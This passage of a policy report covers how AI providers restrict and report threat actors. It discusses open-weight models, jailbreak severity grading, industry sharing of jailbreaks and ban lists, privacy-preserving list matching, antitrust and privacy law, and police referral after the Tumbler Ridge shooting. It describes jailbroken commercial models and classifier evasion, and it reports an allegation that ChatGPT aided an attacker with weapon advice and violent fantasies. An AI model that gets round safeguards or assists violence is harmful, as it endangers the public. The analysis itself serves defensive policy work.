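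The NCSC's finding suggests that for many current attacks, A is close to F. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency did not say what shares of the attackers used open models and resold access. This matters a lot to providers because they can act only against resold access.

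In November 2025, Google reported the first malware families it had seen calling an AI model while running. According to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, they used models such as Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. Google can close the account that malware uses to reach Gemini, but an attacker using an open-weight model can switch to another copy.

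Yet hackers go to a lot of trouble to get access to hosted models. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to run its own model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously extorted hotel-booking companies attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic found that the attacker wanted access to a Claude model the company had not yet released and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. Hackers would have little reason to do this if they could do the same work with a model they can download for free.

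### How much delay a restriction can buy

How much a restriction helps also depends on how long other models stay behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag of open-weight models at less than a year. Anthropic similarly forecast that rivals would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, but it did not predict when anyone would release such a model's weights. On some tasks there may be no lag, because weaker models found the same software flaws that led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

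Suppose an open-weight model takes nine months to match a new hosted model. If the provider takes three months to find and ban a threat actor, the ban can deny the actor that level of capability for at most six months. If the actor regains access through a relay two months after the ban, the ban works for only those two months. Withholding the hosted model from the public could deny the capability for all nine months, but legitimate users would wait just as long.

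After nine months the actor has still not fully caught up, because the best hosted models have also improved. Whether this gap matters depends on the task. Once an open-weight model can write a convincing scam email, a scammer gains little from a better one. Hackers compete more directly with defenders, and an attacker with a nine-month-old model may be looking for flaws that defenders have already found and repaired with a newer one. The delay therefore helps more if defenders use it, as the Project Glasswing partners did, and less if nobody installs the repairs.

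The gap between the best models and the alternatives can widen suddenly. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates advanced AI. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Until other models can do the same, denying a skilled attacker access to those two probably prevents more harm than it would have a few months earlier.

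Distillation can shorten the delay for everyone. Zhipu has a commercial stake in open-weight models, so hacking skills that it copies from a hosted model may end up in one that anyone can download. Mitchell reports that Google also faces large distillation campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts. Excluding a distiller may therefore reduce A for many other threat actors, a benefit the provider will leave out of the formula if it considers only what the distiller itself would do.

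### The dispute over open-weight models

Supporters of limiting open releases argue that nobody can reverse them. If a model that could help someone make a biological weapon became available to download, hosted providers' bans would lose most of their effect on anyone with the hardware to run it. They want developers to keep a model's weights private once tests show that its dangerous abilities exceed some threshold. Models below the threshold could remain open.

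Opponents argue that such a limit would hurt defenders, researchers and smaller companies first. A hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company would lose access to new models as soon as the rule took effect. A criminal could still buy a stolen key, use a relay or run a model downloaded earlier. Opponents also worry that the rule would leave a few large companies in control of the most capable systems, and that fewer outsiders could examine those systems or compete with them.

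The evidence on ordinary hacking mostly supports the opponents. Attackers do use open models, as the NCSC found, but largely to exploit familiar weaknesses. A threshold meant for exceptional abilities would not cover a model like Qwen2.5-Coder, and one low enough to cover it would also cover most models useful for programming. Attackers would still have resold access to hosted models. The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones may not be.

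Supporters of a limit have a better case in biology. The avian influenza researcher had to use weak models because Anthropic's classifiers protected the strong ones. If an open-weight model had the same biological abilities as Fable 5, users could remove its safeguards and run it without classifiers. Protecting a population against a new pathogen is also much harder than repairing software. However, there is no evidence in these cases of an attack or a plan for one. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to do work that could be misused, not that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent.

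It is less clear whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Giving both sides the same model may therefore help attackers more at first. But Chismon worried that autonomous defences were too immature to rely on, and taking open models away from defenders would not fix that. Over the summer, software makers issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. By November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks, so any advantage defenders had may not have lasted long.

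Verified access to hosted models could replace some of what defenders would lose. It would not help people who fail the vetting, live in an excluded country or cannot let their data leave their machines. Open-weight models may be the only capable ones available to them.

Criminals can steal computing power as well as accounts, so the hardware needed to run the largest open models is a weaker barrier than it looks. Mitchell describes an intruder who broke into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics processors to keep unauthorised AI work running. The cloud provider can stop this when it notices, so the hardware requirement still hinders careless thieves.

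A limit on releasing model weights would also need support from several countries. If only American developers withheld their weights, both threat actors and hospitals could download Chinese models.

On balance, the evidence supports a narrow threshold for abilities that could help cause mass deaths, provided that the main developers in different countries adopt it. The evidence gives little support to limits aimed at everyday cybercrime. A developer could also host a model first and release its weights later, after tests and early use have shown what people can do with it. The delay would give defenders time to prepare, and researchers would still get the weights eventually.

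### How to tell whether a restriction worked

In its weapons cases, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the actor, and says that this shut down the whole operation. The bans may have shut down the operation on Claude, but the weapons developers kept the relevant expertise and hardware they already had. Determining whether the bans reduced harm would require knowing what the developers did next.

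The time a provider takes to detect misuse is a better measure when compared with the time the harm takes. In the campaign Google described, an attacker went from a compromised cloud system to mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took about three hours to go from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems. Detecting either attack the next day would have been too late to prevent the initial theft, though it could still have limited what the attackers did with the stolen access. Detection within a week might be soon enough for a propaganda campaign that needs months to build an audience. Providers could report the share of operations they stopped before the main harm occurred, as well as their average detection time.

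The rate at which banned actors return measures how well bans keep them out, but a provider that fails to detect some of those who return will underestimate it. If 60 of 100 banned actors return, a provider that recognises 50 of them reports a return rate of 50%, while one that recognises only 20 reports 20% and appears to be doing better. To check its detection, a provider could pay testers to get themselves banned and then try to come back. It would know how many testers had returned and could count how many it had missed.

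If demand stays the same, resale prices show how hard access is to get. Mitchell reports that average underground prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and some AI coding tools more than doubled in 2026. Providers may have made stolen accounts scarcer, but demand also rose sharply, which would push prices up even if enforcement had no effect. Sales figures would help separate the two causes. If prices rise while sales fall, restrictions are probably working, and if both rise, demand is the more likely cause. Even then, many buyers may be ordinary people who want cheap access, not threat actors.

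The most important measure is harm to victims, such as money lost, records stolen or people deceived. Providers usually cannot see this harm themselves, so they need figures from victims, police and security companies. National totals are not enough to show whether bans failed, because the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported might have been larger without them. Researchers could compare a gang's victims before and after it lost access, and check whether similar gangs that kept their access followed the same pattern. They may struggle to find gangs that don't use AI. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says it is now safe to assume that all threat actors use it in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

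The number of bans is much less informative. Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts and caused Alibaba little delay, but it cut off LKM Company's whole network by closing one. The total can rise because a provider gets better at finding threat actors, misuse increases, one operator spreads the same work across more accounts, or the provider accepts weaker evidence and bans more innocent people. A provider that stopped relays from opening accounts would have fewer to ban.

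## Sharing findings between AI companies

A warning from Anthropic could have helped the other American company that Zhipu took its hacking puzzles to. Such warnings reduce the harm an excluded actor can do with the best alternative model only if the model's provider hosts it and acts on the warning. Companies already pass on some tips, as OpenAI did with the Kenyan political posts. A permanent arrangement could spread warnings faster and more widely, but it could also spread mistakes just as fast, and the companies compete for the same customers.

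### What one company can tell another

| Finding | Use to the receiver | Risk to customers | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | It can test its own model and repair the weakness | Low, unless the example contains a real user's text | Low, though it may reveal how a rival's safeguards work |
| An indicator, such as a network address or payment detail | It can search its records for the same infrastructure | Moderate, because unrelated customers may share an address | Usually low |
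| An account identifier, such as an email address | It can find the same user directly | High, because it tells another company that a particular person is under suspicion | Moderate, because it reveals some of a rival's customers |
| The name of an attributed actor | It can connect scattered accounts and look for the actor's known methods | High, because a wrong name can cut off a whole organisation | High if the actor is itself a competitor |

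Jailbreaks are the easiest findings to share, because they don't have to identify anyone and some work on several companies' models. Account identifiers are the most direct, but threat actors can easily change them. For example, a list of banned email addresses would have missed the relay account behind the poxvirus grant application. Anthropic linked that account to earlier ones by its connections.

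A company that identifies a threat actor to another company needs to include its evidence and its level of confidence. For example, if Anthropic says it has medium confidence that an actor is a contractor with government clients, and the receiver writes down only "government contractor", the receiver has recorded a tentative judgement as fact.

### Grading jailbreaks

Companies also need a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. When the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, the two had no agreed scale for comparing their views. Anthropic has since published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its other partners in Project Glasswing.

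The draft uses four criteria.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily can a threat actor obtain it? |

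The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The assessor can raise the calculated level, for example when nobody can fix the weakness soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero for capability gain, because every security scanner detects it. The technique that led to the Fable 5 restriction would probably also score low, since other models could find the same flaws.

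Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for one jailbreak at a time, but it could let companies excuse a weakness that many of them share. If five models all give attackers the same help, each company can argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing. A leak from a shared collection could also make every jailbreak in it more severe, because the discoverability criterion gives zero to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the full score to a public one.

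### The Frontier Model Forum

The main formal channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

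- flaws in frontier models, including jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate the models or gain unauthorised access to them, with details of possible threat actors and indicators
- model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

The agreement mainly covers serious risks to national security and public safety. A romance scam or a network of fake news sites would probably fall outside it, even if the evidence were strong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive, including profiling threat actors, improving detection and strengthening safeguards. Banning a particular customer is not on the list, though better detection may lead to bans.

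The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology and hacking that could be harmless or dangerous. The Forum reports that sharing has improved its members' safeguards, but it has published no count of the items exchanged, no before-and-after measurements, and no independent audit. Outsiders therefore cannot check how quickly members share, whether recipients act on what they get, or whether any customer has wrongly lost access as a result.

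Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The Forum also argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. But an annual count of items shared, accounts matched and errors corrected would not reveal jailbreaks or trade secrets.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the results of this sharing are not public. The campaigns that Anthropic described in September mostly took place after April, so sharing did not stop them, though they might have been larger without it.

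The Forum also reaches only some of the companies a banned actor could turn to. The developer of Grok, one of the four platforms in GAO's test, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that a different group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. With several exchanges, more companies would get warnings, but a correction made in one exchange might never reach the others.

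### Comparing lists without revealing them

If two companies swap lists of banned users to find the ones they have in common, each learns the email addresses of everyone the other has banned, including people who have never been its customers.

The companies could first hash the addresses. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters that looks random. The same address always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly run the function backwards. They could then exchange the strings and look for matches.

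The weakness of sharing hashed email addresses and phone numbers is that anyone with the list can hash a guess and check whether the result is on it. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. Email addresses are harder to guess, but old data leaks contain plenty of real ones to try. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not the two companies sharing the list, because both need the key.

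Private set intersection solves this problem. It lets two parties find the entries their lists share while hiding the rest. One common version works like this:

1. Companies A and B write their identifiers in the same format and hash each one into a number. Each company also chooses a secret number.
2. A raises each of its hashes to the power of its secret and sends the results to B.
3. B raises those results to the power of its own secret and returns them in the same order. It also sends A its own list, raised only to B's secret and in random order.
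4. A raises B's list to the power of A's secret. Any identifier on both lists now has the same value in each, so A can see which of its entries match.

This works because the two secrets can be applied in either order with the same result. For example, if an address hashes to 5, A's secret is 3, and B's secret is 2, then A's copy becomes 5³ = 125 and then 125² = 15,625. B's copy becomes 5² = 25 and then 25³ = 15,625. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that prevents anyone from feasibly working out the secrets from the results. B cannot test guesses against A's list without A's help, because it does not know A's secret.

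Each company still learns how long the other's list is, and A can decide whether to tell B about the matches. A dishonest company could also fill its list with the addresses of journalists, or of a rival's likely customers, to find out which of them the other company had banned. Limits on the length of lists and the number of comparisons would make this harder, and an auditor could check that each entry came from a real investigation. The method finds only exact matches, so changing one character of an address prevents a match.

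The Forum says its system is secure and confidential, but its public descriptions do not mention private matching. Even a perfectly private comparison of lists would not show whether the people on them belonged there.

### How one company's mistake spreads

Suppose a company shares a list of 10,000 banned accounts and 2% of the bans are wrong, so the list includes 200 innocent people. Three other companies copy the list and automatically ban anyone who matches. The 200 wrongful bans become 800 if all of these people use all four services, or 500 if only half of them use each of the other three.

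The damage from mistaken bans can grow faster than these totals, because a person banned by one company can switch to another's model, while a person banned by all four may have no comparable hosted model left. That person may also not know that all the bans came from the same error.

A safer rule is to treat a match only as a reason to open a review. The figures in the following table hold if everyone on the list uses all four services and reviewers at the three receiving companies decide correctly in 90% of cases.

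| | Ban on a match | Review on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusions by the first company | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongful exclusions by the other three | 600 | 60 |
| Total wrongful exclusions | 800 | 260 |
| Correct bans by the other three | 29,400 | 26,460 |
| Reviews needed | 0 | 30,000 |

Reviewing the matches prevents 540 wrongful exclusions but leaves 2,940 threat actors' accounts open. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 5,000 hours. The receiving companies can reduce the danger by blocking the riskiest requests from matched accounts while they investigate, and by starting with the actors who could do the most harm. If they tell the first company whom they have cleared, that company can correct some of its original 200 mistakes.

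The review has to rely on the receiving company's own evidence. If reviewers mostly defer to the first company and clear only 20% of the innocent people, 480 of the 600 extra exclusions remain. But the receiving company may have little evidence about a new customer, which will tempt reviewers to trust the list.

Copied bans can look like independent confirmation. A company that shares its ban list may notice that three others have banned the same person and become more certain that it was right, although all three relied on its list. Recording who first reported each entry would prevent this. Entries also need expiry dates, since an internet provider may later give the same IP address to someone else.

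The 2% error rate applies to the original list, and bad matches, such as those based on a shared VPN exit point, can add more errors.

### What older schemes can teach

Banks, energy companies and other businesses have exchanged warnings about hackers for decades through information sharing and analysis centres. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who may see a warning. The labels range from red, which limits a warning to its named recipients, to clear, which lets anyone publish it. AI companies could use the same labels when they share jailbreaks and network addresses.

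Most of what these centres exchange concerns machines and software. If a bank wrongly blocks a server, its staff may lose access to a website until someone corrects the mistake. If AI companies wrongly list a person, that person can lose access to a tool they need for work. Cybersecurity practice is therefore a better model for sharing relay addresses than for sharing customer names.

Social media companies have a closer equivalent in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share hashes of terrorist images and videos. Unlike the hashes used for email addresses, these can still match after someone slightly alters a picture. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove a matching post, since the same video may be propaganda on one account and part of a news report on another.

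Civil liberties groups have criticised this database because outsiders cannot examine its contents for mistakes. A shared list of AI accounts would have the same problem. Unlike a video, an account can also change hands, so if a criminal misuses a stolen account, its rightful owner could end up on every company's list.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition. Courts assess most of these agreements by their actual effects on the market, a standard called the "rule of reason". Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to harm competition. Sharing customers' identities, how much they use or what they pay is riskier, because companies could use the information to avoid competing for those customers.

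Agreeing to refuse the same customer is even riskier, because it may amount to a group boycott. The risk is especially high in distillation cases, where the excluded customer is often a rival developer. A company faces less risk if it receives the evidence and makes its own decision, which is another reason to use a match only to open a review.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, stated that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate that law. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the national security think tank FDD, notes that the statement did not cover information that reveals important business details or affects prices. Evidence of distillation may include large amounts of customer data, so companies cannot safely assume that the statement covers it.

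In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to restore the guidelines' safe harbour for groups with a combined market share of up to 20%. The largest AI companies would probably exceed that share, so they would gain more from ICLE's proposed safe harbour for sharing cybersecurity intelligence. As an example of how uncertainty deters cooperation, ICLE cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public.

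In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. As of mid-November, they do not appear to have issued any for AI companies. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts questioned opposed a formal exemption for AI safety cooperation but thought guidance would be useful. They were asked about agreements to slow the release of new abilities. Such agreements threaten competition far more than exchanging jailbreaks does.

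Without waiting for general guidance, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge it. ProMarket, a site about competition policy, recommends this process as a way to keep a defensive coalition of AI companies from becoming a cartel. A letter would not rule out a state challenge, because state attorneys general also enforce antitrust law, and *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, by the law firm Wiley, lists information sharing among their priorities.

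Congress could offer firmer protection. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect companies that collaborate in good faith and solely to address certain AI security risks. It would create an affirmative defence, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A company could still be sued but would win if it proved that it had met the bill's conditions. This protection is narrower than an exemption, and courts could still punish companies that used security as a pretext.

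AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them agree to slow development. The Trump administration called that request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Combining it with the request for protection when sharing threat information could make that protection harder to win, even though the case for it is stronger.

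### Privacy law and the 2015 Act

Privacy law limits what companies can share even when antitrust law does not. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an email address is usually personal data, and hashing it does not necessarily change that. A company needs a lawful basis for sharing it, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, and should share no more than necessary. If the company later corrects or deletes a wrong record, it generally has to tell everyone it sent the record to. That duty could stop some errors from spreading if the company keeps track of the recipients.

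In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can disclose the contents of customers' messages, but gives them more freedom to share account records with other companies. It is unclear how far the law covers conversations with AI models. A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by sharing a short description of the misuse and the relevant indicators instead of the conversation. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (May 2026) asked the antitrust agencies to consider privacy protections in any new guidance on collaboration.

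The strongest US protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government, limits their liability for doing so, and includes an antitrust exemption. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

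The Act was not written for AI models, and it fits some findings better than others. It clearly covers the address of a server that controls malware, whether an AI company or a bank discovers it. It may also cover a jailbreak, because it includes methods of defeating a security control. Coverage is less certain for distillation through fraudulent accounts, and propaganda falls outside the Act. These gaps are large, but Schiff's office goes too far in stating that no equivalent protection exists for sharing AI threats.

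The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, and again for several days after 30 January 2026. Congress has since kept it in force with short extensions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that this pattern makes planning difficult for companies.

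Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the Act lapses again, sharing will not become illegal, but companies will lose its protection for anything they share during the gap.

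## Passing information to and from police and intelligence agencies

An AI company can close a threat actor's account, but it has to rely on the police to arrest the owner or search their home. Sometimes only the company knows of a reason for the police to act. Intelligence agencies can learn who is behind an operation from information the company does not have.

Companies give information to the state in three main ways.

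| Route | What the state receives | What prompts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure in an emergency | A particular user's conversations or account details | The company believes that someone's life or safety is in danger | The company has to guess what the user will do |
| Disclosure under legal process | The data that a court order, warrant or subpoena specifies | An investigation that is already under way | Police must already know whom to ask about |
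| General threat report | A description of an operation and its methods | The company decides to publish it or brief officials | It rarely helps to stop a particular person |

### What the law allows in an emergency

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars the online services it covers from disclosing what their customers write. One exception, in Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code (reproduced by FindLaw), applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it to disclose the relevant messages to a government body without delay. A parallel exception covers account records.

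The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. A provider that reports a harmless user does not break this law, as long as its belief was honest. The Act defines a government body as an American one, so a US company with an urgent warning about a user in Canada may have to rely on a different exception or go through a US agency. All this assumes that the Act covers conversations with AI models, which is unclear.

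The emergency rule suits a planned shooting better than most hacking. A gang that steals customer records seldom endangers anyone's life, although one that shuts down a hospital might. Another exception allows a provider to disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which could cover illicit distillation but not an attack on somebody else. A third allows a provider to give police messages that appear to concern a crime, but only if it obtained them inadvertently. A company would have trouble arguing that it obtained messages inadvertently if it found them with a classifier built to look for crime.

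Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also permits but does not require emergency disclosure. Unlike under section 2702, the company must tell the person concerned, in writing and without delay. The law also lets a company give the authorities information on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime, including one that someone is about to commit.

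The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it learns of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, but it is not settled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including six children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

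O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the user to the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her. They banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral.

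About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police after the Tumbler Ridge suspect described gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told The Verge the company tries to balance privacy with public safety and to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals.

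A ban does much less to stop a person planning a shooting than to stop a hacker, because it takes away one of the hacker's main tools but doesn't take away a gun. It may also stop the company from seeing what the person is thinking. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed.

In November, a Mother Jones investigation alleged that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If any of this happened after OpenAI banned her, the company had lost track of a user it had already judged dangerous enough to exclude.

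O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and reviewers no longer expect a user to name the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

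OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. A new threshold usually applies only to new cases, however. If OpenAI had reapplied its criteria to old bans as it changed them, it might have referred this account before February. Reviewing every old ban would take a lot of work, but a company could start with the few its own staff had argued about.

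The word "imminent" remains a problem. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still commits the company to notifying the police when there is an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The attack came about eight months after the ban. Reviewers could have been right in June that nothing was imminent and still have missed the most important warning they would get about this user. A standard based on how serious and credible the danger is, regardless of timing, would fit such cases better but cover many more people.

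Nobody can show that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have visited her and found no grounds to act. But they could have compared the warning with information that OpenAI lacked, such as earlier calls to the same address or access to firearms, and such information may make a weak signal alarming.

### Reporting too little and reporting too much

The harm from reporting too much is harder to see, because it falls on people who never make the news. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and 10 of their owners will later attack someone.

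| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 4 | 8 |
| Other people referred | 96 | 1,992 |
| Police time, at five hours per referral | 500 hours | 10,000 hours |

The loose threshold catches four more future attackers but also refers 1,896 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 474 for each additional attacker. If the police can prevent only half of the attacks they hear about, the number rises to 948 for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept that ratio if a referral led to a tactful phone call, but they might not if it brought armed officers to the home of a novelist or a teenager in distress.

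Over-reporting can also make threats harder to detect. People who expect ChatGPT to report them to the police may stop telling it about violent thoughts, so OpenAI loses the warning and the chance to direct them to help. Police who receive 20 times as many referrals may spend less time on each one.

Companies face more pressure to avoid missing an attack than to avoid reporting someone by mistake. In September 2026, British Columbia announced a lawsuit in California against OpenAI over the company's failure to notify the police (Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). Victims and their families have also sued. The province asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). But someone a company wrongly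 reports may never learn why the police came, and so has little chance to sue.

Canada's federal government has taken a different approach in Bill C-34, which it introduced in June. The chatbot provisions of the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) require a service to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. The provisions do not require the company to call the police, but it must disclose any criteria it uses for doing so, how many times it notified the police and which forces it told. It must publish most of this, but not the circumstances of individual cases.

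Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group campaigning against the bill, argues in an Epoch Times article that it will still lead to over-reporting. He writes that companies facing unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will pass doubtful cases to the police to protect themselves. Police could then read conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The government's review of the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

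Neilson is right that a service cannot interrupt dangerous conversations without checking a great many harmless ones. His claim about the police is weaker, because a company can comply with the crisis provision without telling the police anything. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge probably give companies a stronger reason to over-report than the bill does. The bill could still change. As of 5 December it was before a parliamentary committee, which will consider amendments in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

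Counting referrals would not show how many were mistaken. The reporting rule in Section 2702 gives a better indication. Each year, the US attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, and summarise the basis for disclosure in cases it closed without criminal charges. The rule does not cover disclosures to local police, who are likely to handle many threats of violence. A similar rule for every police force would help companies learn where to set their thresholds for referral.

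### When governments ask for data

Governments can also demand data about users they are already investigating. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or equivalent before it gives US authorities account details, and a warrant or equivalent before it gives them conversations. Its Irish subsidiary, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires an order authorised by an Irish judge, and authorities elsewhere usually have to go through their government's channels to Ireland. This protects users but can be slow, even for German police investigating someone in Germany.

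The number of requests to OpenAI has grown quickly, as its periodic reports and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page show.

| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations and other content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 government requests for content, but only one of 10 emergency requests. The table of disclosures does not explain the difference. Some requests may have been incomplete, or OpenAI may have found no emergency or no matching data. The numbers of requests are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and they exclude cases that OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative.

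Emergency requests skip the court, so a provider has good reason to be careful with them. Bloomberg reported that in 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had forged such requests. A threat actor could send a forged request to an AI company to find a dissident or a victim. OpenAI accepts requests only through a dedicated portal, and requires officials to explain why they cannot obtain a legal order in time. A portal does not help if a hacker has taken over a real officer's account, so the company may also need to call the police force on a number it already has.

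Police may also request a user's data after the company has deleted it. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days if police ask, and for another 90 if they ask again, but it warns that it may not otherwise keep the records. A company that bans an account over a possible crime could save the evidence in case police need it, but it would then hold sensitive conversations about people who may be innocent.

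OpenAI and Anthropic normally tell users about a government request for their data, except in emergencies or when legally barred from doing so. This notice gives an innocent user a chance to object, but it can also alert a threat actor, who may then destroy evidence.

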